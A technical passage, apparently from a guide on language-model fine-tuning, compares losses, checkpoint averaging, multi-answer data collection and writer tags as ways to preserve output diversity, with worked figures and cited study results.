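For a single demonstrated token, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

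g(q_t) = (1 − q_t)^γ − γ q_t (1 − q_t)^(γ−1) log q_t

With γ set to 3, as in the paper, a demonstrated token gets 0.4 percent of its normal update if its probability is 0.9, 38 percent if it is 0.5, and 129 percent if it is 0.1. If most writers open with "Sure", the model soon almost stops learning from them but keeps learning from those who open with "Blot".

TOFU (Tempered Focal loss) combines this weighting with GEM:

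L = −g(q_t) β log s_t

The training code treats g as a fixed number. It computes g from the ordinary probabilities because the sharpened ones would make rare tokens look even rarer and give them too much weight. Klypa and Cherednichenko set γ to 3 and β to 0.8.

Neither focal loss nor TOFU has the demonstrators' mixture as its optimum. Suppose the demonstrators split 90/10 between two tokens. The average update is zero when the model gives the more common token a probability of 90 percent under cross-entropy, 82 percent under GEM with a β of 0.7, about 65 percent under focal loss, and 64 percent under TOFU. Focal loss and TOFU therefore add variety, but they make rare mistakes more likely as well as rare styles. A mistake that one demonstrator in ten makes at a single token would appear in more than a third of the answers. Short training runs stop well before this point, which is probably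 why the quality scores below fall so little.

λ-PR, the loss that Verine and colleagues proposed after finding that temperature could not restore coverage, is more drastic. It multiplies the cross-entropy of the token at position l in an answer of n tokens by

w = λ^((l−1)/n) × q_t / (α + (1 − α) q_t) if q_t ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

with δ = αλ^(1/n) / (1 − (1 − α)λ^(1/n))

The cutoff δ makes training ignore any demonstrated token that the model already predicts confidently. For example, if α is 0.5 and λ^(1/n) is 0.9, the cutoff is 0.82. The fraction in the middle of the formula gives less weight to very improbable tokens, which are more likely to be errors. The setting λ controls the trade-off between variety and quality.

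### The test on stories and short requests

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared the five losses on six general models. Each model continued 100 stories from four-sentence openings and answered 129 short, simple requests. They sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and a Llama model scored quality from 0 to 5. The table shows the results for Mistral-12B, one of the models that had only been pretrained. A lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording.

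| Training | Stories, Self-BLEU | Stories, quality | Requests, Self-BLEU | Requests, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU brought the variety of stories almost back to the base model's level and kept most of the gain in quality. λ-PR produced by far the most varied text and scored best on Self-BLEU, which measures variety but not quality, but its text was the lowest in quality.

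Cross-entropy made the wording more repetitive in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories, where Self-BLEU fell from 24.9 to 22.3. This model had already been through assistant training, and before SFT it kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of continuing the story. Because it wasn't a base model in the usual sense, the result doesn't show that cross-entropy can add variety to one.

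Klypa and Cherednichenko trained lightly, for a single epoch on Alpaca with QLoRA, which compresses a model's weights to four bits and trains only small added matrices. Full fine-tuning may reduce a model's variety more, so a new loss would have more variety to preserve. They got similar results when they repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback.

The gains are harder to interpret for an assistant's voice. One teacher model wrote all of Alpaca, and nobody measured how much its answers varied. If they were repetitive, the cross-entropy model may have reproduced them accurately, and TOFU's extra variety may have come from the base model. The main tests also cut answers off after 64 tokens, so they would often miss a closing offer. TOFU kept its lead with limits of 256 and 512 tokens and on NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers, but neither test counts the features that answers share. *Rethinking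 Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories can keep the same openings and emotional arcs even after training with such methods.

The maths tests show the drawback of a flatter model more clearly. The results for GEM and TOFU varied so much between runs at temperature 1 that Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled both at 0.3, but they kept cross-entropy at 1. A developer who wants varied stories and reliable arithmetic from one TOFU model may need two temperature settings. With Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 81.7 to 88.0 percent, but it lowered the average success rate, the relevant measure for users who see only one answer, from 60.1 to 46.8 percent.

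### Adding entropy directly

A more obvious remedy is to keep cross-entropy and add a bonus for entropy. Li and colleagues tried this with a weight of 0.1, and the model inserted fragments of foreign words and code into its sentences. They attribute this to the bonus's enormous gradient for very unlikely tokens. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that the gradient is enormous only with respect to a token's probability, and shrinks to zero with respect to the token's score, which is what training changes.

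The bonus can still cause the nonsense. If a token that no demonstrator uses has a low enough probability, the bonus pushes it up more than cross-entropy pushes it down. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and a model that is otherwise nearly certain, this happens when the token's probability is below about 1 in 22,000. Each such token gains very little, but Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so together they can take a noticeable share of the probability.

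Higher entropy may not help even when the text stays coherent. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an entropy bonus during SFT raised token entropy but did not increase the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

A February 2026 method tries to add variety only where several continuations make sense. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, add a penalty to the cross-entropy of some tokens:

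L = −log q_t + M (q_t − ½)²

M is 1 where the model's two most likely tokens have an unusually low combined probability, and 0 elsewhere. In the main experiments, M is 1 at about 30 percent of positions. At these positions, the penalty weakens the push towards certainty without reversing it. A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.9 gets 28 percent of its usual update, and the update reaches zero only when the probability is 1.

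When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered AIME maths problems, Self-BLEU was 43.1 with cross-entropy, 38.5 with GEM and 35.6 with SED-SFT. But SED-SFT seems poorly suited to breaking a strong habit. If an assistant opens 90 percent of its answers with "Sure", its two most likely openings have at least 90 percent of the probability, so M may well be 0 at that position. The rule that protects fixed words in a calculation would then protect the stock phrase too.

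### Weight decay, noise and averaged weights

Two common safeguards against overfitting barely changed entropy in Li and colleagues' experiments, where cross-entropy alone gave 0.42. Entropy was 0.41 with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, and 0.43 with NEFT, which adds random noise to the input embeddings during training. Neither improved the programming result much (76.6 percent with weight decay and 75.6 percent with NEFT, compared with 75.5 percent for cross-entropy alone). NEFT did well in the chat comparison, partly because it made answers longer. Li and colleagues suspect that weight decay fails because it affects the distribution of answers only indirectly, through the weights.

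Averaging the weights of two versions of a model works better. The original method, WiSE-FT, averages a fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues average a late SFT checkpoint with an early one, usually saved after the first epoch:

w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late

Unlike a base model, the early checkpoint has already learnt the format of an answer, and it has lost less variety than the late checkpoint. The averaged Gemma-2-2B solved more school maths problems, both on the first attempt and in at least one of many attempts. Dang and colleagues also sampled the late checkpoint at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, but this did not match the final averaged model's results over many attempts at any point in training. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but less accurate, whereas averaging improved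 both variety and accuracy.

This is the best evidence here that changing the weights can do something that a sampling setting cannot. However, the evidence comes from maths, and the study did not measure stylistic habits. Averaging might reduce a closing offer that rose from 70 to 90 percent of answers over ten epochs, because it is less common in the early checkpoint's answers. It would do little to reduce an offer that already appeared in 95 percent of answers after the first epoch.

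### What later training does to the gains

None of these experiments tests whether the variety survives training on human preferences. Klypa and Cherednichenko leave open how their losses affect later reinforcement learning. The other two groups continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers, and reported accuracy.

| Llama-3.2-3B, average of eight maths tests | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
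|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| GEM | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| SED-SFT | 22.0 | 37.7 |

GEM's answers had more varied wording, but it ended three points below cross-entropy. Chen, Liu and Meng think this is because GEM adds variety even where only one token is right. Their evaluation may also have put GEM at a disadvantage, because it used a single answer at temperature 1 on five of the eight tests. SED-SFT's lead is fragile, since raising the share of positions that the penalty skips from 70 to 80 percent reduced its score to 35.7, the same as cross-entropy. Chen, Liu and Meng do not say whether they measured Self-BLEU before or after the reinforcement learning, so their Self-BLEU comparison also doesn't show whether the variety lasted through that training.

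Dang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved faster from the averaged model than from either an early or a late checkpoint. They also prove that, in a simplified problem with several equally good options, training eventually settles on one option if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. This happens because a lucky early choice becomes more likely and so earns more reward. With the penalty, they prove that the good options keep their starting proportions. Neither case restores variety that SFT has removed, which is a good reason to protect it before reinforcement learning.

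Preserving variety during SFT is unlikely to be enough when judges prefer a particular style. In the invented example, preference training added 1.71 to the log-odds of a closing offer. If 90 percent of the demonstrations had ended with an offer, the final rate would be 98 percent after ideal SFT with cross-entropy and 96 percent after GEM. If 55 percent had, the rates would be 87 and 86 percent. This assumes the same shift in every case, but a more varied SFT model gives judges more pairs that differ in style, which could make the shift larger or smaller, depending on what the judges like.

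### Choosing by aim, cost and risk

Before changing the loss, a developer should run the earlier check for overconfidence on held-out demonstrations. If the model passes and the suspected trait is as common in its answers as in the demonstrations, cross-entropy has worked, and a different loss would only make the model match its data less closely. If the model is overconfident, one of these methods may help.

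| Aim | Option | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the demonstrators' proportions | Cross-entropy, fewer epochs, temperature 1 | A shorter SFT run | The model may not learn the task fully |
| Reverse the narrowing from a long run | Average an early and a late checkpoint | No training if the early one exists | Evidence from maths only |
| Offset a low temperature that the product needs | GEM, with β equal to that temperature | A new SFT run at about the usual price | Answers too loose if the temperature rises |
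| Give a program or judge more candidates | GEM or TOFU | A new SFT run and a search for the best temperature | Worse single answers |
| Prepare for reinforcement learning on maths | Averaged checkpoints or SED-SFT | Little for averaging; a new run and tuning for SED-SFT | SED-SFT's gain may vanish with other settings |

λ-PR, at the settings Klypa and Cherednichenko tested, damages quality too much for any of these aims. For a general assistant, averaging is the sensible first experiment because it is cheap and easy to undo. GEM comes next, since its optimum is known and a developer can set β closer to 1 if the answers become too loose.

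To test any of these methods, the developer should give the old and new models the same unseen prompts and compare their answers with the writers' demonstrations. If 70 percent of the demonstrations end with an offer of further help and the old model's answers do so 90 percent of the time, a new model at 72 percent is an improvement. A new model at 50 percent has more entropy than the old one but is just as far from the demonstrations, since both miss by 20 percentage points.

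## Labelling the writers and collecting several answers per prompt

If each prompt in the training data has one answer and nothing records who wrote it, a new loss cannot recover what another writer would have said. Developers can supply this information by collecting several answers to the same prompt and telling the model who wrote each one.

### What several answers add

When a prompt has k answers, the training target gives each one a weight of 1/k, so a single answer would get all the weight. Suppose five writers drawn from the 50/30/20 mixture answer the tablecloth prompt, and three write in style A, one in B and one in C. The loss on that prompt is lowest when the model splits its answers 60/20/20 between the three styles.

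Two random answers from the full mixture match in style 38 percent of the time. If a model memorises k independent answers and picks among them at random, two of its samples are the same demonstration with probability 1/k. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the mixture. The expected match rate is therefore

1/k + (1 − 1/k) × 0.38 = 0.38 + 0.62/k

| Answers per prompt | Samples that match in style |
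|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 41% |
| Unlimited | 38% |

Collecting a second independent answer per prompt is enough to show whether both styles suit every prompt or each prompt calls for just one. Suppose 70 percent of the answers in a dataset use style A and the rest use style B. With one answer per prompt, the two cases look the same. With two, the styles differ on 42 percent of prompts if every prompt gets the same 70/30 mix, and on none if each prompt calls for one style.

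Five answers are still too few to show how common a rare view is. If 10 percent of writers hold a view, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five answers expresses it. There is a 33 percent chance that exactly one does, in which case the target gives the view 20 percent, twice its true share. A developer needs 29 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing the view at least once. These errors average out over many prompts, so a model that learns from similar prompts can still arrive at 10 percent overall, but it can't learn much about how opinion divides on any one of them.

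The answers also have to be independent. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains on several reference answers per prompt, but they all express the same meaning in different words. This can vary a model's wording but adds no views. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian (2026) takes a model's successive attempts at a problem, removes the earlier attempts from the context, and trains on each attempt as if the model had written it alone. With 200 attempts, the trained model solved 244 of 600 problems that the base model had missed with the same number. This helps when one correct solution is enough, but attempts that avoid repeating each other overrepresent rare answers. Three tablecloth answers written this way might open with "Sure", "Blot" and "Depends" once each, however common each opening is among the writers.

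### More answers or more prompts

A developer who can pay for 10,000 answers could buy one for each of 10,000 prompts or five for each of 2,000. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so they carry less information about how common a trait is overall. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, n answers in groups of k are worth

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

answers to separate prompts. With ρ at 0.3, the 10,000 answers in groups of five are worth about 4,500. New prompts are therefore the cheaper way to learn the overall frequency of a habit, while repeated answers show how much writers differ on the same prompt.

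Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested this trade-off on maths. In each run, they sampled about 64,000 solutions from one teacher model and trained on the correct ones. The runs ranged from 128 solutions for each of 500 problems to four for each of 16,000. For each of the four base models, average accuracy was almost the same across this range, so collecting several answers per prompt need not make a model worse at maths. But the experiment didn't measure variety, and 500 chat requests would cover a much smaller share of what users ask than 500 maths problems cover of maths.

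In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) kept the number of judged answers fixed and spread them over fewer and fewer prompts. The trained model beat its starting point in about 57 percent of comparisons with two answers to every prompt, 58 percent with four answers to half the prompts, and 53 percent with 128 answers to one prompt in 64. The drop is weak evidence against SFT on all 128 answers, because they trained only on the best and worst answer to each prompt, so the last model also learned from one sixty-fourth as many pairs as the first.

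A reasonable compromise is to spend most of the budget on new prompts and collect about five answers to each of a few hundred open-ended ones, where writers are most likely to differ. Some of these open-ended prompts and their answers should be kept out of training to provide the human baseline for measuring variety. The story prompts that Peeperkorn and colleagues selected are more useful for studying rare views because they have 50 human answers each. A view held by 10 percent of writers would be missing from all 50 answers only 0.5 percent of the time.

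### Telling the model who is writing

The other remedy is to put a tag before each demonstration, such as "writer 17", or a short description of the writer. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and w for the writer. An untagged model has to learn the mixture

p(y | x) = Σ p(w | x) p(y | x, w)

whereas a tagged model learns p(y | x, w), one writer's answers at a time. When someone uses the assistant, software draws a writer in the desired proportions and supplies the tag.

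If both models were perfect, their answers would have the same distribution. Real models differ because the untagged one has to keep inferring who is writing. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few Reddit-like sentences can push a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit into a "Reddit mode". A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to infer it.

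In the earlier example, writer A opens 90 percent of answers with "Sure" and writer B opens 20 percent that way. If long training has made an untagged model overconfident, it underestimates the probability that B is the writer after seeing "Sure", so some answers that should have continued like B continue like A. With B's tag in place, the model doesn't have to infer the writer from that word.

Picking the writer at random outside the model also keeps the sampling settings from changing the mix of writers. A low temperature makes the untagged tablecloth model favour the most common opening, but with tags the writers stay at 50/30/20, even under greedy decoding. A low temperature still exaggerates each writer's habits. At 0.5, A would open with "Sure" 99 percent of the time and B 6 percent of the time, so their outputs would differ more than the real writers' answers did.

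The choice of writer tag should depend on the prompt, as p(w | x) does. If a writer contributed only recipes, the model has no examples of them answering legal questions, so it would have to invent a voice when their tag is put in front of one.

### When the tag is left out

A model trained with tags may do badly without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Five hidden choices, each between two sets of rules, determined the grammar of every sequence. Depending on the model, tags revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices for half of the training sequences. Blank markers replaced the tags in the other half. The table shows how often each model completed a sequence grammatically without tags.

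| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 82% |

Models trained with informative tags had not learned to infer the grammar from a few tokens, even though half of their training sequences required it. They recovered once the prompt contained enough evidence. Their average loss without tags was no worse than the untagged model's, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

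A user's request may contain a lot of information about the topic but little about which writer should answer, so the start of an untagged answer may resemble the short prompts in this experiment. The experiment used small models and artificial grammars, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over. The software should still always supply a tag, which takes little effort, and the developer should test what happens when it doesn't.

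A tag at the start of a conversation may also lose influence as the conversation gets longer. To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues gave their models a separate input for control signals, which the text cannot overwrite. If nobody sets the controls, the model predicts them for the next passage. Castillo and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods. But the method requires a new pretraining run, and its signals describe features of the text rather than individual writers.

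### Attributes instead of writers

An early form of tagging for assistants labelled each answer rather than its writer. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score answers from 0 to 9 on attributes such as quality, humour, creativity and toxicity. They used it to label OpenAssistant's 48,800 conversations and another 348,600 from a second dataset, then trained an assistant with the scores as part of its input. Next, they had the assistant generate answers for a quality score of 9 and every combination of the other scores found in the data, scored these answers, and trained it again on them.

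Dong and colleagues tested their 43-billion-parameter model on 80 prompts, and GPT-4 gave its answers 104 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's total score. They used greedy decoding and set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else, including humour and creativity, to 0. The benchmark therefore covered only one of the many settings the model could take. A conditioned model released with fixed tags will likewise have a single voice.

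Attributes also merge writers with the same scores, and drawing every combination of scores equally often makes rare combinations as common as popular ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method does not enforce the requested scores. Its revised version samples several answers and trains the model towards those that better fit the scores.

### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train a model on sequences that each contain a description of a source followed by several answers from it, in random order. They leave out the description in a fifth of the sequences. The data come from more than 90 tasks they assembled in which many answers are valid, including survey responses, individual people's preferences, poems in a set form and random draws. They compute the loss only on the answers and train for one epoch.

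The model has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading probability across everything the source might say. It can predict later answers better by working out the source's habits from the earlier ones. Sorensen and colleagues trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters from three families and tested them on new tasks. The table averages results over the families and compares these models with the developers' own base and assistant models. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, and it is zero when two distributions are identical.

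| Measure | Base | Assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid answers in 100, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The ordinary assistants usually gave valid answers but repeated them, while the base models gave varied answers but needed examples to do the task. Spectrum Tuning combines much of the assistants' validity with much of the base models' variety, and its answers match the target distributions far better than the assistants' do. It improves on the base models less consistently, with a better match in 10 of 21 comparisons, a tie in 10 and a worse match in one.

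The benefit seems to come more from the choice of data than from putting several answers in one sequence. When Sorensen and colleagues trained on only the first answer in each sequence, the model gave 37.9 different valid answers from a description and had a divergence of 0.067, about the same as the full method. The later answers mattered when the prompt included examples. Training on a small set of tasks with single correct answers gave 12.7 different valid answers, compared with 21.8 for an equally small set of the varied tasks.

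Most of these tests count distinct answers or compare multiple-choice distributions, so they don't measure voice in long replies. On held-out free-text tasks, the method predicted new answers no better than the base model in 29 of 33 comparisons. In a test on chat requests with Google's Gemma, it produced more distinct usable answers than either baseline on one set of prompts. On another set, it produced only about as many as the base model and often ignored requirements such as "In five words". It also did worse than ordinary assistants on general ability tests. A company could use the data and training method, but the resulting models are not substitutes for a chat assistant.

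### Whether models can learn individual people

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing writer tags. In its two datasets, the same four people judged pairs of sentences and explained each decision. The writers had individual habits, but these were hard to see in any one explanation. A classifier identified the writer of a single explanation in the first dataset about 57 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. It reached 96 percent when given groups of 50 explanations.

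They then asked models to imitate each person. For the first dataset, the table shows how confident a classifier was, on average, that a group of outputs came from the intended person.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier only, no training | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| SFT with separate weights for each person | 0.85 | 0.91 |
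| The same, plus preference training | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The preference training favoured the target person's explanation over another person's equally valid one. On the second dataset, prompting Qwen3 with a profile and examples did about as well as SFT (0.95 and 0.93), so training is not always necessary.

Chen, Hong and colleagues also trained one set of weights on everyone's data, with a tag identifying each person, and report much weaker separation between the voices. Adapters, which are small sets of added weights, worked better, but each writer needed a separate set. The equation shows what a tagged model should learn at the optimum, but not that a model will use a tag well after a few hundred examples per person.

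*FAVoR* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one shared adapter and a private adapter for each of 50 blog authors. The shared adapter learns from all of them how to continue a post, and each private adapter learns what is particular to its author. Han and colleagues report that this kept the authors easier to tell apart than standard ways of combining their updates did, with a small loss in the quality of the continuations. Their baselines average weight changes from separate devices, so the blending they found may be stronger than in ordinary SFT on pooled text.

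Naming a persona in the prompt is cheaper than either method but less reliable. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), personas drawn from experts' doctoral theses changed a model's annotations less than switching to another model did. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that frontier models struggled to imitate everyday authors' writing even when given a few samples of it. There is still little evidence about written answers. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) concentrates on judgments such as whether a text is toxic, and a model can predict a person's verdict without sounding like them.

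### Balancing what goes into training

Tags don't help a writer who barely appears in the data, so the choice of training answers still matters. The simplest step is to cap each writer's share. A developer who discarded answers until the three tablecloth writers had equal shares would keep 60 of every 100. Multiplying the loss on each answer by 0.67 for A, 1.11 for B and 1.67 for C also balances the writers but keeps all 100 answers, which are then equivalent to about 87 equally weighted ones. But a higher weight works much like extra repetition, so the model will memorise C's answers first.

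Giving each writer an equal share is a choice about whose voices the assistant should have. It also gives a careless writer as much influence as a careful one, so the developer should remove errors before setting the shares.

Filtering each style separately stops the judge from changing the proportions of styles. The earlier filter raised the share of correct drafts with bullet points from 37.5 to 64 percent. If the developer instead keeps the best-scoring 35 percent of drafts with bullet points and the best 35 percent without, the dataset is just as large, and the share stays at 37.5 percent because both styles have the same acceptance rate in the selection formula. Ranking each writer's answers separately preserves each writer's share in the same way, and nobody has to define a style. The judge can still favour long answers within each group, and if bullet points make some answers better,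 the developer gives up part of that improvement.

Existing methods do something similar for topics. Li, Li and colleagues describe one, CaR, that groups examples by meaning and takes the best from each group. In their tests, going from the narrowest to the widest selection raised the trained model's score by one point or less, which suggests that covering more topics in the answers does no harm but helps little. In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025), one coverage method beat random selection by 2.6 points with 3,000 examples but scored 0.2 points below it with 6,000.

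Jinnai and Honda found that choosing preference data by a quality score works better when the choice also rewards diversity. They scored each answer by its average similarity to the other answers to the same prompt, so the most typical answer scored highest. Choosing pairs by this score alone produced a model that reward models rated above the starting model 55 percent of the time, slightly worse than choosing pairs at random. Adding a bonus for pairs whose answers differ from each other raised this to 60 percent. The experiment didn't cover demonstrations, but a filter for them that rewards typical answers would also discard minority styles.

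### What could go wrong

The 96 percent figure also raises a privacy concern. If 50 short explanations are enough to identify one of four people, replacing names with numbers does not make their writing anonymous, and a model that imitates them well could be used to impersonate them. Chen, Hong and colleagues call for consent and restrictions on how people use such models. Han and colleagues keep each author's text on that author's device, but caution that the shared updates could still reveal memorised text or someone's identity. Tagging clusters of eight or ten similar writers would expose individuals less and give the model more examples per tag, but it would blend the voices within each cluster.

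Tags for nationality, age or politics risk turning groups into caricatures. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another use a certain phrase. At a temperature of 0.5, a model given each group's tag uses the phrase 69 and 31 percent of the time, which widens the gap from 20 points to 38. Preference training that rewards recognisable imitation can also exaggerate differences between groups. Tags based on what particular people wrote are safer than descriptions of what a group is supposed to be like.

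Users may find a changing voice confusing. Choosing a writer at random once per conversation keeps the voice the same between replies, but someone who asks for five stories will get all five from the same writer. Facts and safety advice should not depend on which writer is chosen. If a tag faithfully reproduces a writer who gives reckless medical advice, the model will give that advice whenever the software selects that tag. Separate tags at least let testers find the problem by questioning each voice.

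The evidence is weakest for product-scale assistants. The experiments with individual writers involve four annotators or 50 bloggers, and none trains a general assistant on writer tags and then applies preference training. If judges prefer closing offers from every writer, preference training could make the tagged voices converge again.

### Measurements that would show success

A developer should have the assistant answer the same prompt twice, drawing a new writer tag each time, and compare that pair with held-out answers by two random people. The assistant's two answers should share ideas and traits about as often as the two people's answers do. The developer should also count traits separately for each tag. If one writer ends 95 percent of answers with an offer of further help and another ends 20 percent that way, an assistant that makes the offer 57 percent of the time under both tags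 has the right average but does not distinguish the two writers.

Authorship classifiers can test whether the tags work, provided they judge groups of answers. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) measures how far a classifier's accuracy falls when an assistant rewrites people's messages. A developer could compare accuracy on the writers' own held-out answers with accuracy on the tagged model's answers in the same way. Chen, Hong and colleagues use a score that also detects exaggeration:

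(target − others) / (human − others)

Each term is the classifier's confidence that the text is by writer A. "Target" is for outputs with A's tag, "others" is for outputs with different tags, and "human" is for A's real answers. If these are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.90, the score is 0.77. A score of 0 means the tag has no effect, 1 means the imitation is as recognisable as A's real answers, and anything above 1 suggests that the model exaggerates A's style.

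To find out whether tags are worth using, the developer can train the same base model on the same demonstrations with and without them, and check correctness and safety separately for each tag. Both versions should then go through preference training and be compared at the product's usual sampling settings. If the untagged model already matches the held-out writers under those conditions, the tags add privacy risks and maintenance without increasing variety.
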